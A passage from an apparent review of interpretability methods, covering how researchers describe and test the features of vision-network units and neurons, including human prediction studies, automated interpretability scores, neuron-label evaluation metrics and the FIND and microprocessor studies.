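A computer can also describe features automatically without naming them. The simplest way is to fit the same tuning function to every unit, as Joseph and colleagues did for the direction of a rolling ball. This gives each unit a preferred direction and a tuning strength. The fitting is automatic, but a person chooses the stimulus property and the form of the equation, and the wrong form can hide something important.

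Tilbury and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery*, used language models to search for the form of an equation that predicts a neuron's response to the angle of a stimulus. Each candidate equation was a short computer program. The language models wrote new programs based on how well earlier ones had fitted the recordings and on plots of the errors. Harris (2025), one of the researchers, reports that the search took 45 minutes and cost $8.25.

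The resulting curve has the form

r = exp(−|θ|ᵖ)

where θ is the distance from the preferred angle, measured here in units of the curve's width, and p sets the shape of the peak. The usual bell-shaped curve has p = 2. According to *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes*, a later summary of the work, the best values for neurons in mouse V1 were close to 1, which gives a sharp point. A tenth of a width from the peak, the response has fallen by 1 percent if p is 2 and by almost 10 percent if p is 1. Butts and Goldman's argument that a neuron is often least informative at its peak assumed a smooth peak, so it may not apply to these neurons.

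The new equation also predicted how variance is spread across the activity of many neurons, which the search had not tried to fit. This activity can be split into independent patterns, ranked by how much variance each explains. In mouse V1, the variance of the nth pattern falls roughly as n⁻⁴, so doubling n divides it by about 16. Smooth tuning curves would produce a much faster fall.

The reason is easiest to see for neurons that share one tuning curve and differ only in their preferred angle. The patterns are then waves around the circle of angles, and the variance of the nth pattern is proportional to the square of the nth wave's strength in the tuning curve. The curve exp(−|θ|) has a sharp peak, which takes many fine waves to form. Its nth wave has strength 2/(1 + n²), so the variance falls as n⁻⁴ when n is large. The curve exp(−θ²) has a smooth peak, and the strength of its nth wave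 is proportional to exp(−n²/4), which is nearly zero after the first few waves.

This prediction is much stronger evidence than a slightly better fit to the same neurons would be, since an equation with an extra parameter will nearly always fit better. A verbal label would have missed the difference between a neuron with p = 1 and one with p = 2, because "responds to vertical stripes" fits both equally well. The search still involved language, because the language models explained their changes in comments as they wrote the programs, but the equations were selected by how well they fit the recordings. The method's main limit is that someone had to know that angle mattered. It would be hard to start such a search for a V4 neuron that prefers glossy, eye-like shapes, because nobody knows which variable to put on the horizontal axis.

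A researcher can describe a unit without words by grouping its exemplars by visual similarity and presenting the groups. A polysemantic unit that responds to cats and cars should produce two groups, whereas a single label would have to mention both or leave one out. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) first forms such clusters, then writes a separate hypothesis in words for each. It generates images from every hypothesis and measures what share of them activates the unit. The clusters could also be tested without the words, by checking whether new images that resemble one group activate the unit. The result would depend on the similarity measure, and the one Klindt and colleagues used came from a network trained on labeled classes.

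Researchers can also cluster the neurons. *Rotation-equivariant predictive modeling reveals the functional organization of primary visual cortex* fits a model to neurons in mouse V1 and groups them by their fitted response functions, ignoring differences in preferred orientation. The neurons formed a continuum with around 30 denser regions. Each region had its own combination of properties, such as suppression by a surrounding pattern or by stripes at another angle. These properties occurred independently, in every possible combination, so naming 30 cell types would make the boundaries between groups seem sharper than they are.

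## How well can people predict a feature's response from pictures alone?

People can often see that pictures belong together without finding a word for what they share. Someone who understands a feature in this way should be able to predict how it responds to a new picture. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, along with two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range. Participants picked the new photograph they thought activated the unit more, without having to name the feature. Someone guessing at random would be right half the time.

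### Photographs or synthesized images?

Ten people took part in the first experiment, which used units from InceptionV1. They chose correctly 82 percent of the time when the reference images came from feature visualization and 92 percent of the time when the references were exemplar photographs from ImageNet. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with the photographs. Without references, they were close to chance. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and did not expect them to work better.

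A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. With a single strongly activating reference image, participants were right about 73 percent of the time when it was a photograph and 65 percent when it was synthesized. With the full set of references, accuracy rose to 91 percent for photographs and 72 percent for synthesized images.

Photographs have an advantage because the two test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit responds to natural images. This is a fair reason to use photographs, but it doesn't show whether participants learn what causes the response. For example, InceptionV1's unit 379 responds to curves, but a participant who simply matched clocks with clocks would often be right.

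### Predicting what happens when part of a picture is covered

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested more directly whether people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of it. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, covering the eyes should lower its activation more than covering the grass.

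Participants who saw synthesized images were right 67 or 68 percent of the time. Those who saw exemplars did about as well, at 66 to 67 percent, as did those who saw exemplars blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Synthesized images ought to have done better on this test, since they can leave out things that merely accompany the cause. Participants with no references were right 60 percent of the time. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden, regardless of the unit, scored 63 percent.

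The references therefore added at most eight points to what people could guess from the photograph itself. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the small gain, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the participants. However, the test was crude, because every square was 90 pixels wide regardless of the feature's size, and in some pairs the two copies activated the unit almost equally. People tended to do better when the two activations differed more.

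### Larger models and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compares nine models on the original task, using more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. The models had from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images. With exemplars as references, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every model, and no model did better than InceptionV1, the oldest of them.

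The 80 percent accuracy came from tests with photographs at the very ends of each unit's range. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the experiment with photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation. Only one image in a hundred activates a unit more strongly, yet accuracy fell sharply with exemplars and almost to chance with synthesized images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

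The researchers considered whether this change was unfair, since a unit might respond to one thing at its peak and to another just below it. They found that the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, and concluded that the unit was probably behaving the same way throughout. The smooth taper is weak evidence for this. ResNet-50's "snow and skiing" unit responds to dogs at lower activations, and such a shift can happen without a gap in the distribution. Whether or not a unit's behavior changes, a good score on the easy task is little evidence that a person understands its moderate responses.

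### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. Klindt and colleagues had already used computed image similarity in place of human judges, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed the idea into a machine interpretability score. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating references, E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a test image q and a set of references. The calculation is

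d(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

p = σ(α[d(q⁺) − d(q⁻)])

Here q⁺ is the test image that activates the unit more, q⁻ is the other one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The constant α sets how confident the answers are. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4. Then d is 0.3 for q⁺ and −0.1 for q⁻, and with α = 5 the probability p of a correct choice is σ(2) ≈ 0.88. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

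The score correlates closely with human accuracy, at 0.98 across the conditions of the nine-model study and 0.80 across single units. Because each unit's human accuracy was estimated from only about 30 answers, even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82 across single units. The researchers then used the score to choose the 42 untested units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two networks, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with a correlation of 0.85. Choosing extremes makes a high correlation easier to get, but the researchers made the predictions before collecting the answers, so the results could have contradicted them.

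The results depend heavily on the similarity measure. The researchers used DreamSim, which compares the activations that two images produce in several vision networks tuned to match human judgements of similarity. With two older measures, the correlation across units fell to 0.70 and 0.50, although the ranking of whole models hardly changed. Some of DreamSim's networks also learned from captions, as CLIP did, so language influences the score even though the task contains no words. If DreamSim scores two images as similar, a unit that distinguishes them may look harder to interpret than it is.

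A network can score highly without having learned anything sophisticated. Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through training and found that it scored above chance before training began, apparently because many of its units depended on colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined while the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones, which people find harder to recognize.

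They also scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. InceptionV1 scored highest, and more accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Sparse autoencoders raised the average score in one ResNet-50 layer from 0.85 to as much as 0.92, but offered little improvement in an InceptionV1 layer that already scored 0.91.

### Being right by elimination

Both the human task and the machine score have a loophole. If the least activating references all show corn, a participant can rule out a test photograph of corn without any idea of what the unit responds to. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said that the least activating images were important to their decisions.

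In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues measured how much this helps. They reused trials from the nine-model study but replaced the strongest exemplars with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th of 50,000. These images carry almost no information about what the unit prefers, so participants should have been guessing. They were right in 60.0 percent of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent of 1,840 trials for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, both significantly above the 50 percent expected by chance.

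The original accuracies, rounded, were 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32. Subtracting each model's own baseline leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 27 for ViT-B/32, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

Another reasonable correction is to divide each model's gain over its baseline by the most it could have gained. This maximum is 40 points for ResNet-50, which has the higher baseline, and about 46 for ViT-B/32. By this measure, the models tie at about 58 percent. The baseline may also overstate how often people use elimination when the strong references are informative. The control is therefore a good reason to distrust ResNet-50's three-point lead, but a much weaker reason to believe that ViT-B/32 is ahead.

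The machine score rewards elimination too, because it subtracts the similarity to the weak references. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.3 to both the strong and the weak references, while q⁻ has a similarity of 0.3 to the strong references and 0.7 to the weak ones. Then d is 0 for q⁺ and −0.4 for q⁻, and p is again 0.88, even though q⁺ and q⁻ are equally similar to the strong references.

Elimination still provides some evidence of understanding, because knowing what leaves a unit inactive is part of knowing the unit. For many of the monkey neurons that Karantzas and colleagues modelled, the suppressing images had a structure of their own. But we can't tell from a score that mixes both kinds of knowledge whether a person understands what activates the unit most. One way to limit the problem is to show a single set of references. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), participants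 see one group of 24 images from the top or bottom of a unit's range and choose which of two other groups matches it.

### Clicking where a feature is active

Colin and colleagues asked people where in a new image a feature is active, rather than asking them to choose between two images. They also tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared the two and found that testing only neurons can hide differences between models, because some models' neurons are more polysemantic than others'.

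For each feature, the participant sees a synthesized image, nine exemplars, and a heatmap of each exemplar that marks where the feature is active. The participant then clicks on a new image, with no wrong image to rule out, and the researchers compare the click with that image's heatmap.

A raw heatmap value would be hard to compare between features, since some are active in one small spot and others across half the picture. The researchers therefore use ranks. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click, and let p_μ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The localizability score is

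s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

A click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1, and a click on a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5. Suppose a click lands on a pixel with a higher value than 90 percent of the pixels. It scores 0.75 if the feature is compact and its mean is above 80 percent of the pixels, but 0.9 if the feature is spread out and its mean is above only 50 percent.

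Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks don't always average 0.5. In the same two examples, they would average 0.35 for the compact feature and 0.5 for the spread-out one. So the score is, if anything, slightly too low for compact features. It also allows some shortcuts, since someone who always clicked on the main object might do well on features that follow objects, just as the main-object rule beat chance in the covering experiment.

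The researchers compared six vision transformers. Two were trained on class labels (ViT-S and the larger ViT-B), and the other four were general-purpose models of ViT-B's size. In separate trials, people described each feature in writing and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. "Agreement" is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Model | Localizability (0–100) | With a second heatmap method | Agreement | Confidence |
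|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B has the highest localizability in both columns, and DINOv2 and SigLIP have the lowest. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that general-purpose training makes features harder to interpret. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from the second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The choice of features may also favour the label-trained models, because for each of 559 ImageNet photographs, the researchers tested the three features that mattered most to a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels.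 Features that DINOv2 uses for other purposes, such as judging depth, were unlikely to be included.

### Compact features are easier to find

The best predictor of localizability was locality, or how concentrated a feature's activity is within an image. Colin and colleagues measured it with

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where x lists the heatmap's n values, ‖x‖₁ is their sum and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0. Across the six models, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability and 0.82 with agreement.

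The second correlation is informative because agreement comes from written descriptions, whereas locality and localizability both come from the same heatmaps and could be related for technical reasons. DINOv3 also fits the pattern, since its training added an objective to preserve local detail and it scored well above DINOv2. However, the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how localized a unit's activity was and how well people predicted it. The two results can both be right, because the earlier study didn't ask people where a unit was active and compared individual units, while the newer result compares the averages of six models.

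Six models are too few to show that interpretability is unrelated to performance, which is the paper's other main conclusion. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which was not significant but is almost the same as the correlation of about −0.5 for the machine score across 835 models.

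People were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 came last in both localizability and agreement. Perhaps its exemplars show familiar objects that are easy to describe, while the features respond to something else in the picture. Whatever the reason, a researcher's confidence after looking through exemplars is weak evidence that their answer is correct.

### What does a failed prediction mean?

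Klindt and colleagues take the pragmatic view that interpretability is whatever human judgements show it to be, since philosophers have failed to find exact conditions for membership in many everyday categories. On this view, a unit whose responses people can't predict is uninterpretable by definition. This works as a measure of how useful a set of pictures is to people, but less well as a way to judge the feature, because the result also depends on which pictures people saw, what question they answered and how well they can see the relevant property.

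A person can understand a feature correctly and still predict its activations badly. In the small check that Chiaburu and colleagues ran on their automated score, most people correctly identified the two features as branches and water, but they evidently had trouble turning that understanding into numbers. Their estimates of how strongly each part of a new image would activate the features had average correlations of only 0.51 and 0.63 with the actual activations, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model that produces the automated score.

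People sometimes fail to predict a feature's response because the pictures don't convey what the feature responds to. For example, Kim and colleagues found features that are each active in a single row of the image. Exemplars would hardly help anyone predict such a feature, but a person who knew the row could say where it would be active in any image.

Colin and colleagues suggest a more radical possibility: general-purpose models have developed "superhuman" features, which help with the task but which people cannot readily understand. Low scores are compatible with this but can't establish it, because a better explanation might raise them. Even if no explanation did, the feature could still have an accurate description. For example, a unit might respond to stripes four pixels wide but not to stripes five pixels wide. Few people could judge that difference by eye in a photograph of a tweed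 jacket, but a tuning curve for stripe width would show it exactly, and a computer could use the curve to predict the unit's response to the jacket. Nobody could notice a mistake in such a description just by looking, so researchers would have to find errors by comparing predicted and measured activations.

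## What tests can show that an interpretation is wrong?

A measured activation can count against an interpretation only if the interpretation predicted a different one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that much research on neural networks never makes such a prediction. One of their main examples is the saliency map, a heatmap meant to show which pixels mattered to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps after all the network's weights were reset to random values. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Because people also notice edges, a map that highlights a cat's ears when the network answers "cat" can look right whether or not it reflects anything the network learned.

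Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a vague claim in steps. It is unclear what evidence would count against "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network". "The network contains feature-selective neurons" can be refuted, but it is a weak claim because such neurons could exist without mattering. A stronger claim is that removing units selective for curves lowers accuracy on round objects, and that removing the most selective units lowers it most. The strongest version adds the rival hypothesis that the network relies on directions spread across many units, in which case removing a curve direction should lower accuracy more than removing single units.

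Researchers can try to refute an interpretation in four ways, listed roughly in order of strength. They can predict activations on new inputs, build inputs for which rival descriptions make different predictions, intervene on the feature, or test the method that produced the interpretation on a system they already understand.

### Predicting activations over the whole range

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 new photographs through a network. One unit has an activation of 4 for the ten that show school buses, 3 for 190 that show other yellow objects, and 0 for the other 800. The ten photographs with the highest activations all show school buses, so the researcher labels the unit "school bus". But the activations add up to 4 × 10 + 3 × 190 = 610, and the school buses contribute only 40 of that, or 6.6 percent.

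Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a label as a prediction of when the unit is active. Precision is then the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit, and recall is the share of images activating the unit that fit the label. (Papers that treat the unit as a detector of the concept swap the two names.) Both depend on how high an activation has to be to count as active. The correlation needs no such threshold. If a is the activation and c is 1 for images that fit the label and 0 for the rest, the correlation for "school bus" is

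ρ = (mean of ac − mean of a × mean of c) / (SD of a × SD of c) = (0.04 − 0.61 × 0.01) / (1.224 × 0.0995) ≈ 0.28

The table compares this label with two broader ones, on the assumption that 500 of the photographs show brightly coloured objects, including all the yellow ones.

| Label | Precision and recall if only the top ten count as active | Precision and recall if any activation counts | Correlation |
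|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Yellow object | 0.05 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.997 |
| Brightly coloured object | 0.02 and 1 | 0.4 and 1 | 0.50 |

"School bus" looks like a perfect label for the unit at the high threshold, and "yellow object" looks like a poor one. At the low threshold, "school bus" misses 95 percent of the images that activate the unit, while "yellow object" is a perfect label.

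Researchers often check a label by asking people whether it fits the strongest exemplars. This measures only recall at the high threshold, where all three labels score 1. Checks with generated images tend to err in the other direction. Pictures of school buses would give an average activation of 4 and pictures of assorted yellow objects about 3, so "school bus" would score higher.

Correlation can also fail to show which label is better. If the activations were 10 and 2 instead of 4 and 3, "school bus" would have a correlation of 0.77 and "yellow object" 0.78. Neither label alone describes a unit that responds strongly to school buses and weakly to other yellow objects. The weighted sum 2 × yellow object + 8 × school bus, a kind of explanation Oikarinen and Weng proposed, would fit the activations exactly.

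### Testing the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for rating explanations by spoiling good labels. In the missing-labels test, they unmarked a random half of the images marked as showing a concept, which made the concept too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they marked about as many additional images at random as were originally marked, which made it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90 percent of units in each test, both for real units in vision and language models and for idealized units that matched a concept perfectly.

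Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the IoU used in Network Dissection, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over many thresholds. Recall failed because adding wrong labels never lowered it, and precision failed because removing correct labels lowered it for only 46 percent of real units.

Plain accuracy failed both tests, mainly because most concepts are rare. Suppose a concept appears in ten of 10,000 photographs, and the unit responds to exactly those ten. Mistakenly marking ten more photographs as containing the concept halves the IoU but lowers the label's accuracy only from 100 to 99.9 percent.

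Even correlation failed the extra-labels test when half the images came from the unit's strongest activations and half from a random sample. Researchers had used this sampling shortcut to score GPT-4's explanations of neurons in a language model. Oikarinen and colleagues think the shortcut explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later found low F1 scores for explanations with very high correlations.

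A score must pass both tests to be reliable, but passing them is not enough. The researchers therefore also tried the scores on units whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall.

Measuring correlation with human raters is expensive, because someone has to judge whether the label fits each image. For 50,000 images and three raters, this costs about $600 per label. Rating a small random sample doesn't work for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images show the concept, a random sample of 90 will usually contain none of them. Online raters were also wrong about 13 percent of the time, so a single rater who judged all 50,000 images would correctly mark about 44 as showing the concept and incorrectly mark about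 6,500 others.

For their comparison of labeling methods, Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost in two ways. First, they preferred images that strongly activate the unit and that SigLIP scores as a good match for the label. They then corrected for this choice, so an image ten times as likely to enter the sample as it would be at random counts only a tenth as much. Second, they combined the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is to be present. If the prior probability is 1 percent, two "yes" ratings raise it only to

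0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

A simple majority vote would have treated the concept as certainly present. Together, these changes cut the study's estimated cost from $108,000 to $720, which paid for 1,000 unit-label pairs.

The average correlations for the five labeling methods ranged from 0.12 to 0.19. Even a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 percent of the variance in a unit's activation. Rating errors may have lowered the scores somewhat, and each label could name only one concept, but the labels still left out most of what the units did. The top-scoring method used SigLIP to choose its labels, so also using SigLIP for the prior could have favoured it. It still came first when every image had the same prior.

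### Building inputs that separate rivals

Held-out photographs cannot distinguish between two labels that apply to the same photographs. Suppose none of the yellow objects in the 1,000 pictures is a fruit or a flower. "Yellow object" and "yellow paint" then get the same score. Adding more photographs from the same source may not help, but adding a picture of a lemon would, because a lemon is yellow but not painted.

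*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that makes a translation model use the masculine form for "the doctor" in Spanish. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". A "doctor" neuron would suggest that the model infers gender from profession, while a "male" neuron need not involve any bias. Only sentences about women who are doctors, or men who are not, can distinguish the two.

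An interpreter can collect evidence against an interpretation and still overlook it. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-4 to describe hidden functions by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. One function scored words from 0 to 1 by how closely they were associated with road transport. GPT-4 found high scores for "car" (0.98), "bus" (0.98) and "motorcycle" (0.95), and scores near zero for "airplane", "boat" and "submarine". It concluded that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles, even though it had also tried "train", which scored only 0.13. Trains travel on the ground but not on roads, so that result should have ruled out the broader description.

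A test of this kind can rule out only the rival interpretations that someone has thought of. For example, the OpenAI team's drawings of corners could not show whether its curve detectors also responded to fur.

### What an intervention can refute

An intervention tests whether the rest of the network uses a feature. Suppose the researcher sets the invented unit to zero and the network becomes worse at recognizing school buses. The unit evidently matters for that task, but the result would have been the same if the researcher had called it "yellow object", because setting an activation to zero doesn't involve the label.

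Removing a unit tests its label only if the researcher uses the label to predict where the damage will and will not occur. If the unit's only role is to detect school buses, removing it should not affect how well the network recognizes taxis. If recognition of taxis also gets worse, which a test on school buses alone would not reveal, the label "school bus" is wrong or incomplete.

An intervention that has little effect does not refute a description either, because other parts of the network may perform the same function. Leavitt and Morcos discuss a neuron in a language model that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative. Removing it hardly affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. This is evidence that the network does not depend on the neuron, but the neuron may still track sentiment accurately.

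Removing a unit also shows only how its loss affects a network that was trained with it. To find out whether networks need class-selective units, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, a measure of how much a unit's responses differ between classes. Reducing selectivity largely preserved the networks' performance and sometimes improved it. A unit can therefore have a clear and accurate label without being important.

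Lee and colleagues add that many interventions are too unreliable to support a precise claim. Changing a feature may alter several behaviors, or work for some inputs but not for similar ones. Several features may also produce the same change, and there is no principled way to tell which one the network normally uses. They cite a case in which researchers found a direction for refusing requests in a language model's activations on chat conversations, but the direction did not generalize to ordinary web text.

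### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers that engineers understand completely. The chip has 3,510 transistors of the kind they studied. Other researchers had photographed it and reconstructed its wiring accurately enough to simulate every transistor. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviors.

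"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed transistors one at a time from a simulated processor and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might report a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". That description would be wrong even though the game needs the transistor, because these transistors help carry out simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that are not specific to any game.

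Jonas and Kording also found that tuning curves could be misleading. They counted how often each transistor switched on and plotted the count against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. A few transistors appeared strongly tuned to brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five they showed had no direct role in setting it. They suggested that the tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

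Other methods revealed parts of how the chip works. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity, for example, contained signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods led to the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

Blanco-Suárez (2017) suggested in a short reply, *are computers like brains*, that the study is better seen as further evidence that brains are not computers than as a measure of neuroscience's methods. Jonas and Kording had anticipated this objection. They accepted that chips and brains differ greatly, but saw little reason to expect the methods to work better on a brain, which is more complicated and harder to manipulate. The objection limits what the chip can reveal about neurons, but it doesn't justify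 inferring "this transistor is for the game" from "this game needs the transistor". That inference is a mistake in any system whose parts serve several tasks.

Jonas and Kording's study is weaker as a criticism of carefully controlled experiments. The chip only started up its games, so screen brightness varied along with everything else the program was doing, whereas a vision scientist would normally change the brightness and hold the rest fixed. Jonas and Kording acknowledged a similar limit in the removal experiment, which might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also thought that a hypothesis about the chip's structure would be reasonably easy to test once someone had the right one. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that these methods do not readily produce correct interpretations than that experiments cannot expose wrong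 ones.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agreed that neuroscientists should test their methods but proposed using artificial neural networks instead of a microprocessor. These networks are more like the brain, since their units add up weighted inputs and acquire their functions through training.

Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network has learned, and Lindsay considers this an advantage for testing interpretation methods. Researchers who already know the answer may steer their analysis towards it without noticing, then credit the method. Lindsay suggests using the method to form a hypothesis about the network, then testing that hypothesis with new experiments. This would be a more demanding test if the method revealed a mechanism nobody had expected. If the method found nothing, however, researchers couldn't tell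 whether it had missed something or there was no simple mechanism to find.

### Functions with known descriptions

A benchmark with known answers can measure how often a method is wrong. The FIND benchmark contains more than 2,000 functions, including equations, operations on strings of letters, and functions that respond to one or two concepts, as a polysemantic unit might. Some have exceptions, such as a function that returns the capital of any country outside Asia. The best agent Schwettmann and colleagues tested, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. It often found the general pattern but missed exceptions in a small part of the range.

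GPT-4 is several generations old, so that failure rate is a poor guide to current agents. The comparison between ways of choosing inputs is more useful. For functions that respond to concepts, GPT-4 succeeded 56 percent of the time when it chose all its own inputs. It tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function that responds to spiders. When it received ten words, two of them related to the concept, it succeeded 89 percent of the time without running any experiments. For functions that map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, it succeeded 92 percent of the time with both examples and experiments, 78 percent with experiments alone, and 74 percent with examples alone.

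The scoring method also made a large difference. For string operations, GPT-4 described each function in words and wrote code to reproduce it. The code passed for 23 percent of the functions and the descriptions for 82 percent. The test for descriptions was more lenient, because another language model only had to use the description to pick the function's real input and output from three pairs. If a function reverses a word and then changes one letter, "reverses the word" could be enough to pick the right pair, but code based on that description would give the wrong output. The code test is more like predicting a unit's activation as a number.

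Data with known answers can also show that a score is unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 sparse autoencoders on artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions, then checked whether popular scores favoured the dictionaries that had recovered those directions best. One intervention-based score uses a probe trained on biased data, such as data with only male doctors, and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears when the dictionary entries most closely linked to gender are removed. When Chanin removed many entries, dictionaries closer to the true directions tended to score worse. On a real language model, the score with 500 entries removed fell as training went on, so a researcher who relied on it could have chosen a barely trained dictionary over a finished one.
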